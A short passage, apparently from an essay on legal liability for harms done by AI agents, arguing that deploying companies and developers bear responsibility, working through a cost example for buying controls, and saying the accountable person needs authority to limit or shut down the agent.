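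Comparing an agent to an employee doesn't excuse the company. Employers generally have to answer to outsiders for harm their employees do in the course of their work. An employee who steals can also lose the job, owe the money back or go to prison, but an agent can't bear any of the consequences, so more of them fall on the company and the people who run the agent. The critics are right to object when a company uses the word "employee" to distance itself from what its agent did, but that isn't a reason to give up the access reviews or monitoring that the comparison suggests.

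Making the deployer liable also gives it a financial reason to prevent losses, which the agent lacks. Suppose a company's agents cause one loss of €40,000 a year, and a control that costs €10,000 a year would prevent half of these losses. A company that bears the losses would save €20,000 a year on average, so it should buy the control. If its customers bear them, the control only adds to the company's costs. The same logic supports making developers liable for faults that a deployer could not reasonably have found, since developers are the ones who can fix the model.

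The company shouldn't put all the blame on the manager who released the payment, since the approval studies suggest that many people would also have missed a bad draft. The person who answers for the agent should have the authority to reduce its permissions, limit how many payments it drafts and shut it down.
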